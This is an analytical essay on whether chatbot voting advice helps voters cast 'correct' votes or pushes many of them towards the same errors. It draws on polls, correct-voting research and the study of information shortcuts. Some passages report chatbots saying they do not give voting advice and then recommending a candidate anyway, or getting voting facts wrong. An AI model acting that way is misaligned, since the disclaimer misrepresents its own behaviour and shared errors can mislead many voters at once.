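# Would AI assistance make voters more competent or more alike in their choices?

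## Why voters ask chatbots, and two predictions about the effect

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in ordinary language. A growing minority of voters use them before elections to find out where candidates stand, to check claims, and sometimes to decide whom to vote for. That help might bring people's votes closer to their own values, lead many people into the same mistake, or do both at once.

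Mia Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, had dozens of local contests on her 2026 primary ballot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, she sent a photograph of the ballot to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and asked whom to vote for. Claude at first gave no recommendation. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and got voter guides and a description of each race. Her hardest choice was for mayor. The top two finishers would advance to the general election, and she wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from being one of them. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt lost.

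This advice required more than matching Taylor's views to a platform, because the choice between Bass and Raman depended on a guess about how everyone else would vote. She also received it only after supplying a political leaning, a type of source she trusted and a goal.

### Why most voters know little

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of voters' ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Gathering information takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may choose to stay uninformed. This is usually called rational ignorance.

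A voter's incentive to study the candidates can be very small. As a way to help the better candidate win, study is worthwhile only if *p* × *q* × *B* exceeds its cost, where *p* is the probability that one vote decides the race, *q* is the increase in the voter's chance of picking the better candidate, and *B* is how much that candidate's victory is worth to the voter. If *p* is one in 100,000, *B* is $10,000, and study raises the chance of picking the better candidate from 50% to 80%, the expected gain is three cents.

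Becoming informed takes the most effort in low-information races, such as those for a local office or a judgeship, about which most voters know little. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites several voters who said they relied on chatbots for these races in particular, where news coverage is thin. Chatbots can save voters a lot of time. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat, spent about 20 hours on research for his previous vote and one hour with Claude's help in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Robert Siebelink of Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor alone and finished his whole ballot in under half an hour.

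An hour of effort is still worth far more than three cents, so Downs's reasoning does not imply that easier access to information will lead indifferent people to study politics. Easier access helps people who vote out of duty or interest and have an evening to spend on research. The same reasoning applies to checking a chatbot's answer, which takes time and almost never changes who wins. Powers followed some of the links he received. Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian and got a name. Afterwards he felt "a bit lazy" and unsure that everything was correct.

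### The tools

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to give useful replies. Without other sources, the model can draw only on its training text, which may contain outdated information about a council race or almost none. Many chatbots therefore also search the web and give the model text from some of the pages they find, which it uses to write an answer. The answer then depends heavily on which pages the search finds. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun to publish material in formats that chatbots pick up easily, such as bullet points.

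ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are general chatbots, consumer products that answer from their training and from web search. A curated chatbot answers from a fixed set of vetted documents, such as an official voter guide. Velez thought that election tools should ideally be curated, but he would not dismiss the general ones, since most voters will never spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have sent them to an ordinary search engine, but chatbots have since become more accurate. A search engine returns a list of sources and leaves more of the work to the reader, while a chatbot gives "a single, fluent answer", according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025), by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

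Voting advice applications, such as Vote Compass and the Dutch StemWijzer and Kieskompas, are older than any of these. The user agrees or disagrees with a list of policy statements, and the program ranks the parties by comparing the user's answers with their positions. It does this by a fixed rule, so the same answers always give the same ranking, and the rule is usually published, so outsiders can check it. General chatbots guarantee neither consistent rankings nor a rule that outsiders can check, but they have wider reach. Erikson (2026) points out in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that voting advice applications attract educated and politically interested people, who often know more already, while many other people use a chatbot daily.

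### How many voters use chatbots

Estimates of the share of adults who ask chatbots about voting or politics range from about 3% to 44%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what pollsters asked. Some people look up facts about voting. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) lists typical questions, including how to register and where the polling place is. Others ask about politics, such as a candidate's record or whether a claim on social media is true. A smaller number ask for help deciding whom to vote for.

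In US polls, more adults report using chatbots to learn about politics in general than about a particular election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44% did so for some purpose, most often to check a claim. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 8% of 5,273 adults said they were using chatbots for information about the coming election. Of that 8%, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check things they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, or some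 eight million people, though a few of them may have wanted a method of choosing rather than a candidate's name.

Pew finished interviewing about two weeks before election day, so the 3% leaves out anyone who first used a chatbot after that, such as while filling out a ballot. An earlier poll suggested higher use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported in May that 15% of 1,892 registered voters thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was only 9% among voters undecided between the parties, whom advice might sway most easily. But 62% of the whole sample expected to use Google Search, which places AI-written summaries above some of its results, so many people will read a language model's account of a candidate without asking for one.

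Two figures for chatbot use around the UK general election of July 2024 come from the same survey of 2,499 eligible voters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 9% used chatbots as a source of political information in the four weeks before the election, and that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research current affairs and political issues. The AI Security Institute converts this 32% into 13% of all eligible voters and says they sought information directly relevant to their electoral choice, which is a stronger description than the paper's. Neither the 9% nor the 13% measures how many people asked a chatbot whom to vote for.

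*How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) found that 4.5% of 2,137 UK adults had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for in an upcoming election, and 14.1% were open to doing so. It also found that 20.3% got political information from chatbots, and suggests that such use may have more than doubled since 2024. That comparison is shaky because 93.1% of the respondents had used a chatbot, against roughly 40% in 2024 (13% divided by 32%). Among chatbot users, the share who consult one about politics is about 22% in both years. If the two surveys counted users in similar ways, the whole rise reflects growth in the number of chatbot users, and a sample in which nearly everyone has used a chatbot is a poor guide to how large that growth was nationally.

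Two other British polls date from the May 2026 elections. Demos, a think tank, found that 20% of adults had used a chatbot or AI search for election information (Local Government Lawyer, 2026). The sample was 2,005 adults (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, 2026). In Scotland, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, about 10% had used one to research policies or candidates, and 7% had used one to help decide their vote. Among 16-to-24-year-olds, 13% had used one to help decide their vote. Those who used AI for political information mostly gave practical reasons: 44% found it faster than other sources and 36% found it easier.

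The Dutch figure measures intention. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to seek advice from an AI tool on candidates, parties or election issues (*Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*). Ten percent thought it likely, 13% said maybe and 77% thought it unlikely. Later writers, including Erikson, cite the 10% as people planning to get voting advice, but someone who only wanted an election issue explained would also have said it was likely. The researchers' extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens is too high because it takes a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be closer to 1.3 million.

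No comparable share is available for Japan's general election of February 2026, only counts and anecdotes. In *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election*, Komine and Hamada (2026) counted 4,700 posts in January in which users of the social network X asked Grok about the election. One man they interviewed suspected ChatGPT of telling him what he wanted to hear, so he told it to advise him as a neutral third party. Voters had little time to decide. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) explains that the prime minister called the election four days before a 13-day campaign, and that the eleven parties published their manifestos only days before the vote.

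A few per cent of adults thus asked chatbots whom to vote for in 2026, perhaps 3% to 7% where pollsters measured this directly. The practice could grow quickly, since 37% of Americans in the Verasight poll were at least somewhat comfortable with it, many times the share who did it. Use is concentrated on a few products. Among Yousefi and colleagues' British respondents, 75.9% used ChatGPT, and no other chatbot reached 30%.

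### What the companies say about recommending candidates

The companies that make the chatbots promise balanced answers. Anthropic has said that users with political questions should get responses that help them "reach their own conclusions". OpenAI referred NPR to a page where it commits to keeping ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral". In the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Google said it had designed Gemini to give a balanced view, and Microsoft pointed out that Copilot encourages users to verify details themselves.

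In practice, helping a voter compare candidates is often close to recommending one. When Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, went through his ballot with ChatGPT, it replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Such a comparison usually favors one candidate. Erikson found that Claude and ChatGPT often say they don't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. The day before the US midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

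To measure how often models refuse to name a party, Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models during the Japanese campaign. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0% to 20.2%. When a profile contained no policy views, GPT-5 Mini refused 55.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.0%, but refusals became much rarer once the profile stated a view. A voter who offers an opinion will therefore usually get a party's name. In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice.

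### Two arguments

The hopeful argument starts from rational ignorance.

1. Many votes do not fit the voter's own values: with full information, the voter would have chosen differently. (Political scientists call a vote that passes this test a correct vote.)
2. The main cause is that information is costly.
3. Chatbots lower the cost.
4. Their advice fits the user's values more often than the user's unaided choice would.
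5. Voters learn from the advice or follow it.

It follows that more people will vote as they would with full information. The argument holds even if chatbots are sometimes wrong, as long as they do better than the voter would alone. But it also assumes that the main obstacle is the effort of getting informed. Someone who votes out of party loyalty, or because they like a candidate's face, may keep doing so however easy the facts are to find.

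The worried argument is about the electorate as a whole.

1. Many voters consult the same few models.
2. When those models err, they err in the same direction, towards the same candidates or parties.
3. Voters follow the advice.
4. The resulting mistakes do not cancel.

The conclusion here is that the election result moves away from the one fully informed voters would have produced. This depends mostly on the last premise. A voter who wrongly picks candidate A offsets one who wrongly picks B, so an electorate can make many errors and still elect the right person. Errors from a shared adviser favor the same candidate, so they add up instead of offsetting each other.

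Both arguments depend on people acting on what a chatbot tells them. If voters follow its advice more readily, more of them could cast votes that fit their preferences, but an error repeated to many voters could also do more damage.

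## Correct voting: whether a choice fits the voter's own values

Both arguments compare the votes people cast with the votes they would cast if they were fully informed. Nobody ever votes with full information, so the comparison needs a definition of a correct vote and a way to estimate those fully informed votes. *Voting Correctly*, a 1997 paper by the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, provides both. It defines a correct vote as one that matches "the choice which would have been made under conditions of full information".

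They offered this as a more realistic standard than classic democratic theory's, which expects citizens to follow politics closely and know a great deal about it. Under the newer standard, citizens do their duty if they vote correctly most of the time, even if they would fail a civics test. The correct vote also depends on the voter's own values, so a socialist and a libertarian who knew everything about a race would both be correct in picking different candidates.

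### The mock campaign

In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) describe a mock election they built so that they could supply the full information themselves. They invented the candidates, so participants knew nothing about them beforehand. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about political attitudes, registered as a Democrat or a Republican, and then followed a primary campaign on a computer screen.

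Psychologists often study decisions with an information board, a grid with a column for each option and a row for each attribute. The boxes stay closed until the person clicks on them. An election is much less orderly, so Lau and Redlawsk used labels that scrolled down the screen, such as "Walker's stand on defense spending". Six were visible at a time, and most people could read about two before the positions changed. Clicking a label opened its text, but while that text was open, other items scrolled past unread. Each kind of information appeared about as often as it had in newspapers during the 1988 presidential campaign, so horse-race news was easier to find than detailed policy positions. About every two minutes, a 20-second advertisement took over the screen.

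*Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (Redlawsk and Lau, 2005) describes a campaign of about 20 minutes with 344 items: 45 on each of six candidates, plus 74 endorsements and poll results. Participants then voted in their party's primary, and most went on to a shorter general election between two nominees.

In the first two of the four experiments, participants also read briefing books with full information on the primary candidate they had voted for and one rival. According to Rutgers' *Richard Lau*, a university profile, in a four-candidate primary the computer picked a rival whose views were close to those of the voter's choice. The researchers encouraged people to switch if the new material gave them reason to, and counted anyone who stayed with the original candidate as having voted correctly.

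The chapter on correct voting in Lau and Redlawsk's book *How Voters Decide* reports that about 70% of voters stayed with their original choice. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) puts the share of voters who chose correctly at about two-thirds.

It is hard to say whether 70% is a good result. The close rival made the test strict, since even a careful reader might waver between two similar candidates, and a wrong choice between them does the voter little harm. In other ways the test was lenient. People tend to stand by a choice they have made. In a four-candidate primary, a voter who stayed with their original choice might still have preferred one of the two candidates whose briefing books they never saw. And a voter who chose between the two books at random would have passed half the time.

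### Calculating the correct vote

Having every participant read briefing books is impractical for most studies, so Lau and Redlawsk also calculated which candidate each participant should have preferred. They rated how well each candidate suited the participant on each attribute, from −1 to +1, and counted the candidate with the highest average as the correct choice. Seven experts judged where the candidates stood on the issues. An attribute counted only if the participant had opened it for at least two candidates, which Lau and Redlawsk took as a sign that it mattered to that person.

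Lau and colleagues report that the calculation agreed with the participants' own verdicts in over 74% of cases. If each method had marked 70% of votes as correct and the two were unrelated, they would have agreed 58% of the time. So the calculation is informative, but it could easily be wrong about any single voter.

For real elections, Lau and colleagues applied the same idea to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. The score of candidate *c* for a given voter is

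score(*c*) = Σ *w*ₖ × *a*ₖ(*c*)

where *a*ₖ(*c*), from −1 to +1, is how well the candidate suits the voter on consideration *k*, and *w*ₖ, from 0 to 1, is how much that consideration matters to the voter. The considerations are of five kinds: party identification, policy issues, social groups the voter feels close to, the candidates' personal traits, and the sitting president's performance.

To avoid relying on each voter's own, possibly mistaken, impression of the candidates' positions, the researchers used the average perception among respondents who scored above the median on political knowledge. The surveys seldom asked people how much each issue mattered to them, so the researchers inferred the weight of each issue from the number of questions a person answered about it. A respondent with no opinion on an issue got a weight of 0 for it, one with an opinion got 0.5, and one who could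 also place every major candidate on the issue got 1. Party identification always had a weight of 1.

Lau and Redlawsk used this method to calculate that about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five US presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. Lau and colleagues extended the series to 2004 and found almost the same average, 75.1%. The lowest figure was under 51%, in 1980, and the highest was just over 85%, in 2004. The 1980 race had a prominent independent, John Anderson, and in some versions of the score a third candidate tends to come out as a voter's best choice.

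In a two-candidate race, guessing would produce a score of 50%. If half the voters always chose correctly and the other half guessed, the score would be 75%. Some of the remaining 25% must also be scoring errors, given how often the calculation and the participants disagreed in the laboratory.

The incorrect votes did not cancel out. Lau and colleagues estimate that if everyone had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004, the Democratic candidate would on average have won about 6% more of the national vote, the Republican about 8% less, and third candidates 2.5% more when they ran. Voters' errors may have favoured Republicans without any chatbot's influence, or the score used to judge correct votes may lean slightly towards Democrats. The survey data cannot easily separate the two explanations.

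### What predicts a correct vote

Lau and colleagues then studied what distinguishes correct voters, using 5,865 respondents from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. The table shows how much the estimated chance of a correct vote changes when each factor moves from one extreme to the other and the other factors are held at typical values.

| Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
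| Candidates differ greatly in how well they fit the voter's policy views, against not at all | +24 |
| Strong party identification, against none | +22 |
| Highest political knowledge, against lowest | +20 |
| Heaviest presidential campaigning in the voter's state, against lightest | +12 |
| Ideologically distinct candidates, against similar ones | +12 |
| Cares who wins, against does not care | +11 |
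| Advanced degree, against no formal schooling | +10 |
| Most statewide ballot measures, against none | −11 |
| A major third candidate, against none | −12 |

The result for education just missed statistical significance. Nonwhite respondents were also about 12 points more likely to vote correctly, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that group loyalties may give these voters useful cues.

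The effects of partisanship and knowledge, two of the largest in the table, are probably smaller than they appear, because the method partly builds them in. The score includes party identification, so partisans who vote for their party are more likely to be counted as voting correctly. So are knowledgeable respondents, because their perceptions are used to define where the candidates stand.

Knowledge also helped some people much more than others. Going from the lowest to the highest level of knowledge raised the estimated chance of a correct vote from 27% to 62% among strong partisans, but made almost no difference among people with no party. The exact figures are not very reliable, since 27% is worse than guessing, but the pattern weakens the hopeful argument. If lack of information were the main obstacle, knowledge should help people without a party at least as much, because they have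 no party label to guide them.

Crowded ballots seemed to make correct voting less likely, especially among educated voters. In states with no ballot measures, the most educated were about 10% more likely than the least educated to vote correctly for president. In states with the most measures, such as California, they were 45% less likely. Perhaps these voters tried to study everything and ran out of attention. But the effect of ballot measures disappeared when Lau and colleagues measured distraction in other ways. Goubin, Lau and colleagues (2025) ask whether a greater ability to vote correctly helps explain why democracies represent educated citizens better, in *The Role of Education in Political Information Processing and Correct Voting*.

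All of these figures are for presidential elections, and the presidency is the office Americans hear most about. Lau and colleagues expect less than 75% correct voting for lower offices, where campaigns are quieter, but the national surveys include too few questions about those races to check this. Many of the voters in the previous section wanted a chatbot's help with such races. Correct voting may have more room to improve there, but there is no baseline for measuring any improvement.

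*Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013), by Lau and three co-authors, compares 69 elections. Political sophistication, experience and motivation again predicted correct voting, but features of the political system mattered more. Correct voting was rarer where many parties ran and where the rules encouraged people to vote for individual candidates. It was more common where parties differed clearly in ideology, where voters could tell who was responsible for government policy, and where they had better access to news media. Parina Patel's doctoral dissertation (2011), on fifteen elections in eight democracies, similarly found that fewer parties meant more correct voting in majority and plurality systems. In proportional systems, correct voting was more common where parties were older and differed more in ideology.

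Part of the effect of the number of parties is due to chance, since a voter who guesses is right half the time with two parties and one time in seven with seven. Rates of correct voting are also hard to compare between studies. The 33-country surveys asked fewer questions, so the score was based on three simple, prominent considerations. The authors think this overstates correct voting because most people get those three right.

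### Congruence, with a worked example

A correct vote can still leave the voter poorly represented. Lau and colleagues compare an election between two centrists with one among four candidates spread across the political spectrum. Voters might pick the best option more often in the two-way race but agree more closely with their chosen candidate in the four-way race.

Congruence measures that closeness. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a standard formula to judge the advice that Google's Gemini gives to German voters. The congruence of a voter with party *j* is

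*C*ⱼ = −Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position, and *w*ᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. Perfect agreement on every issue gives zero. Disagreement makes the number more negative, and disagreement on important issues does so faster.

In their German survey data, positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. The example below uses those scales with an invented voter and two invented parties. Higher position numbers mean support for more social services and higher taxes, for tighter limits on immigration, and for putting growth ahead of climate protection.

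| Issue | Voter | Party A | Party B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Immigration | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Climate and growth | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the voter gives taxes and climate an importance of 5 and immigration a 3. Then

- *C* for party A = −(5×1 + 3×6 + 5×1) = −28
- *C* for party B = −(5×3 + 3×1 + 5×3) = −33

Party A is closer. If policy is all this voter cares about, a vote for A is correct. Now raise the importance of immigration to 5 and change nothing else:

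- *C* for party A = −(5×1 + 5×6 + 5×1) = −40
- *C* for party B = −(5×3 + 5×1 + 5×3) = −35

The correct vote is now B. With immigration at 4, the parties tie at −34. A two-point change on a five-point importance scale, which many people would fill in without much thought, therefore changes which party this voter should choose. Leaving out the importance question does not avoid the problem, because that amounts to weighting every issue equally, which also favors B.

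Raw scores can also mislead when researchers compare voters. Someone who rates everything a 5 gets a score five times as negative as someone with the same views who rates everything a 1, although both are equally close to the party. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this difference without changing any voter's ranking of the parties.

Lau and colleagues used a directional rule for policy issues instead of a distance rule. It multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of the scale by the candidate's. On a scale from 1 to 11, where the midpoint is 6, a voter at 7 is nearer to a party at 6 than to a party at 11. But the directional rule gives the party at 6 a score of zero and the party at 11 a score of five, because only the party at 11 would move policy in the voter's direction. Lau and colleagues tried both rules on their American data, and the results always matched to two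 decimal places. This suggests that the choice of rule matters little in contests between two candidates on opposite sides. In a system with several parties on each side, a moderate voter's best match could depend on the rule.

### Knowledge, good government and tactics

Correct voting differs from political knowledge, since a person who knows only the candidates' party labels may vote correctly and one who can recite every platform may not. In the mock campaigns, Redlawsk and Lau sorted participants by how they searched for information. Those who searched deeply and compared the same facts about every candidate, as textbooks recommend, were usually the least likely to vote correctly. Participants chose their own way of searching, so it may not have caused the difference. Still, higher quiz scores after using a chatbot are not evidence that people vote more correctly.

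A correct vote also doesn't have to be a vote for the better government. In some theories of elections, all voters want the same outcome and disagree only because they have different information, like jurors who all want to convict only the guilty. One candidate is then the right choice for everybody, and a poorly informed person may do best to leave the race blank and let others decide. McMurray, an economist at Brigham Young University, found in US survey data that people were more likely to vote if they were well informed themselves and less likely if others in their state were, which fits these theories. The concept of correct voting doesn't require a shared goal, and it doesn't apply to people who abstain. The two ideas differ less in a race for county treasurer, where nearly everyone wants honesty and basic skill.

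A tactical vote can meet the definition of a correct vote but still be scored as incorrect. A voter may support an acceptable candidate with a better chance of winning to keep out a worse one. Lau and colleagues accept that such a vote can express the voter's true preferences, but say it is hard to distinguish from a mistake using survey data. Claude's advice to Mia Taylor was tactical in this way. If Nithya Raman fit her views best, a vote for Karen Bass would be scored as incorrect. As a check, Lau and Redlawsk replaced people's votes with ratings of how much they liked each candidate, which tactics should not affect, and their conclusions did not change.

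### Who sets the benchmark

Critics can fairly object that someone other than the voter decides what counts as correct. Researchers choose the questions, experts or well-informed respondents place the candidates, and a formula combines the results. Lau and Redlawsk can reply that voters judge their own choices in the briefing-book test. They consider that test easier to defend and use the calculation mainly because it works for every election.

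Lau and colleagues also reply that the weights hardly mattered. Scores calculated with their inferred weights had a correlation of 0.46 with how warmly voters rated each candidate, compared with 0.45 for scores calculated with equal weights. But a method can get the average about right and still give many individuals the wrong party, as the worked example shows. The inferred weights may also have added so little because they were poor measures of importance. Someone who cares deeply about abortion but doesn't know where the candidates stand gets a lower weight for abortion than someone who knows. This error is largest for poorly informed voters, who are the people a chatbot would need to help.

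### Preferences that change or rest on mistakes

The calculation treats a voter's opinions as fixed and identifies the candidate who fits them. But people often adopt the opinions of a party or candidate they already like, and their votes then fit their opinions because the opinions came from the party or candidate they chose. Party identification raises the same difficulty, and *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* notes that scholars disagree about whether to include it in the score outside the United States. The mock campaign avoids much of this problem because participants stated their opinions before they had heard of the candidates. Studies of chatbots can likewise record people's views before the conversation starts. Otherwise, a chatbot that talked users into its own opinions and then recommended the matching party would appear to have helped them vote correctly.

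Recording opinions early does not help if the opinions rest on false beliefs. A voter might want longer prison sentences only because she thinks crime is rising, when it is falling. The candidate who promises longer sentences fits her stated view, and a briefing book about the candidates would not correct her belief about crime. Whether her vote is correct depends on what full information includes. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk mean information about the candidates and parties, while the definition in the 33-country study refers to voters "fully informed about the issues and candidates". Under the wider definition her vote may well be wrong, but none of the scores would reflect that.

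Researchers could instead start from her goal of safety and ask which candidate would do more to achieve it. But they would then have to decide which crime policies work, and measuring correct voting would start to become a judgment about good government. Another approach is to compare people who are alike in most respects but know different amounts about politics. Lau and Redlawsk cite research by the political scientist Larry Bartels, who did this and found that information changed people's preferences. This approach doesn't require researchers to judge any policy, but well-informed people may differ from less-informed people in ways that a survey does not record.

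### Reasons other than policy

People also vote for candidates they trust, for a party their community has always supported, or against an official who has done a bad job. The congruence formula doesn't include these reasons. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that voters' reasons go well beyond the three issues in their study, and they treat a gain in congruence as only an initial test of a chatbot's advice. A voter who rejects the party closest to them on the issues because its leader is corrupt has lower congruence but may still be voting correctly.

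The correct-voting score is broader, since it includes personal traits, group ties and performance in office. Redlawsk and Lau argue that judging candidates by personality is as rational as judging them by policy, and that voters should decide for themselves what matters. But the 33-country study does not count personal favors offered in exchange for a vote, such as a government job or a food basket, as a reason, partly because such bargains often involve a threat to withdraw the benefit.

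Because voters decide what matters, a vote can count as correct even when the reason for it is a bad one. In the mock campaign, participants could open candidates' photographs, and sixty people had rated the candidates' looks in advance. If a participant opened photographs of two or more candidates, the calculation included appearance. A vote for the better-looking candidate could therefore count as correct, even if the participant had taken good looks as a sign of competence and would have dropped that belief on learning it was false.

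## Information shortcuts and when they mislead

Information shortcuts, which political scientists also call heuristics, are simple cues, such as a party label or an endorsement, that people use in place of detailed knowledge. A voter who knows only the candidates' party labels may still vote correctly. If most people can get by on such cues, their ignorance does less damage than it seems to, and a chatbot that supplies more facts would help them less.

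Popkin (1991), in *The Reasoning Voter*, built a theory of voting around information shortcuts. He starts from Downs's point that people have little reason to gather information just to vote better. They pick up what they can from daily life, the news and campaigns, and they test their opinions on people they trust. Popkin calls this low-information rationality, or "gut" reasoning. Voters use a party label as a default, assuming that a candidate holds the party's usual positions until something suggests otherwise. They can also learn from gestures. Popkin argues that George Wallace, the southern governor who had promised "segregation forever", was showing voters that his relations with Black Americans had changed when he crowned a Black beauty queen. Popkin admits that parts of the theory were untested conjecture.

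Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock made a similar case in the same year. They wrote that people can be "knowledgeable in their reasoning about political choices" without knowing very much about politics. But they also suggested, in *Information and electoral choice*, a chapter of their book *Reasoning and Choice* (1991), that well-informed and poorly informed people may make up their minds in different ways.

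### California's insurance measures

The best-known evidence that cues can replace knowledge comes from California. In 1988, after car insurance prices had risen steeply and the legislature had deadlocked, voters faced five competing ballot measures on insurance. The measures were complicated, and none followed party lines. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. Some of the industry's money went to groups that looked like consumer organisations, so voters could easily mistake which side the industry was on.

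Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed people who had just voted. They took a four-question quiz on which of the five measures would enact particular policies, such as discounts for good drivers. The survey also tested whether they knew the industry's position on each measure. Lupia then compared three groups: people who did well on the quiz and knew the industry's position, people who did badly but knew it, and people who did badly and did not know it.

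The table shows how far support for each measure in the two poorly informed groups differed from support in the well-informed group, in percentage points.

| Measure | Did badly on the quiz, knew the industry's position | Did badly on the quiz, did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
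| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Knowing the insurance industry's position seems to have helped poorly informed people vote much more like well-informed people, but the quiz used to sort them made the two groups look almost identical when they were not. If someone left a measure blank and the right answer was "no", the blank counted as correct, so a person ticking boxes at random had about an even chance of landing in the well-informed group. Scoring only the boxes people ticked, and deducting a point for each wrong one, gives a fairer comparison. The gap between well-informed people and poorly informed people who knew the industry's position then grows to between 3 and 8 points. For poorly informed people who did not know it, the gap is 11 to 36 points.

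Lupia also had no control over who knew the industry's position. Those who knew it may have followed the campaign more closely in ways the quiz did not measure. The figures also compare groups, so they cannot show whether individuals voted correctly. Two groups can give a measure the same support even if many people in both vote against their own values. The comparison uses the well-informed group's votes as the standard for correct voting, without any test of whether those people voted in line with their own preferences.

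### Five shortcuts in a mock campaign

Lau and Redlawsk ran mock elections in which they could compare each participant's vote with that person's values and see which cues the person had looked for. They studied five shortcuts, each of which can mislead voters in a different way.

| Shortcut | What it saves the voter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Party label | Learning each position separately | The candidate departs from the party's usual positions |
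| Ideology | The same, using a label such as "liberal" | The voter takes a moderate for a liberal |
| Endorsement | Comparing the candidates, which a trusted group has already done | The group had a different reason than the voter supposes |
| Polls | Studying candidates who cannot win | The voter settles for an acceptable front-runner and never finds a better candidate |
| Appearance | Finding out about a candidate's character | One memorable image outweighs everything else |

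The four experiments had 657 participants, aged 18 to 84. Lau and Redlawsk counted people as heavy users of a shortcut if they opened the relevant items early and opened many of them. Almost everyone used every shortcut at least a little, with between 93% and 98% opening two or more items of each kind. About 43% of the items people opened belonged to the five shortcut categories, but such items were so common on the screen that random clicking would have produced much the same figure. Firmer evidence comes from an experiment that compared the scrolling campaign with an ordinary information board. People relied on all five shortcuts much more when the information kept moving.

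The cues did make up for some missing knowledge. In the last experiment, people who relied heavily on party, ideology or endorsements were better at guessing a candidate's position on issues they had not read about.

The effect of shortcuts on the vote depended on the voter's political sophistication. Lau and Redlawsk analysed 254 votes in primaries and scored sophistication from knowledge, interest, media use, discussion and participation. Among more sophisticated participants, heavy use of party, ideology and endorsements raised the chance of a correct vote by 20%. Among less sophisticated participants, it lowered the chance by almost 21%. The two effects roughly cancelled over the whole sample, so a study that ignored sophistication would have found that shortcuts made no difference. General elections in the experiments showed the same pattern. Lau and Redlawsk argue that this is because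 people who follow politics learn much more from a word like "Republican" or "liberal" than people who don't.

These results are a problem for the idea that shortcuts make up for voters' lack of information, since the people who most needed the help seem to have done worse with it. Participants chose their own cues, though, so heavy use may be a sign of something else, such as haste. The scoring method should have raised heavy users' scores, because the endorsements they opened also helped to define their correct vote, but less sophisticated people still did worse.

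Participants in the laboratory also had nobody to talk to. Conversation with trusted people is one of the main ways Popkin's voters check what they think they know, so shortcuts may work better outside the laboratory.

### When a politician departs from the party

Knowing a lot about politics can backfire when a candidate is unusual. In one experiment, Lau and Redlawsk gave some participants an opposing candidate who was a conventional moderate. Others got a candidate who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others, with the same average position. Among sophisticated participants, heavy use of the party label went with a rise in the chance of a correct vote from 0.55 to 0.81 when the candidate was conventional, but a fall from 0.77 to 0.58 when the candidate was unusual. Less sophisticated participants showed smaller effects in the opposite direction. Only 178 people took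 part in this comparison, so the figures are rough.

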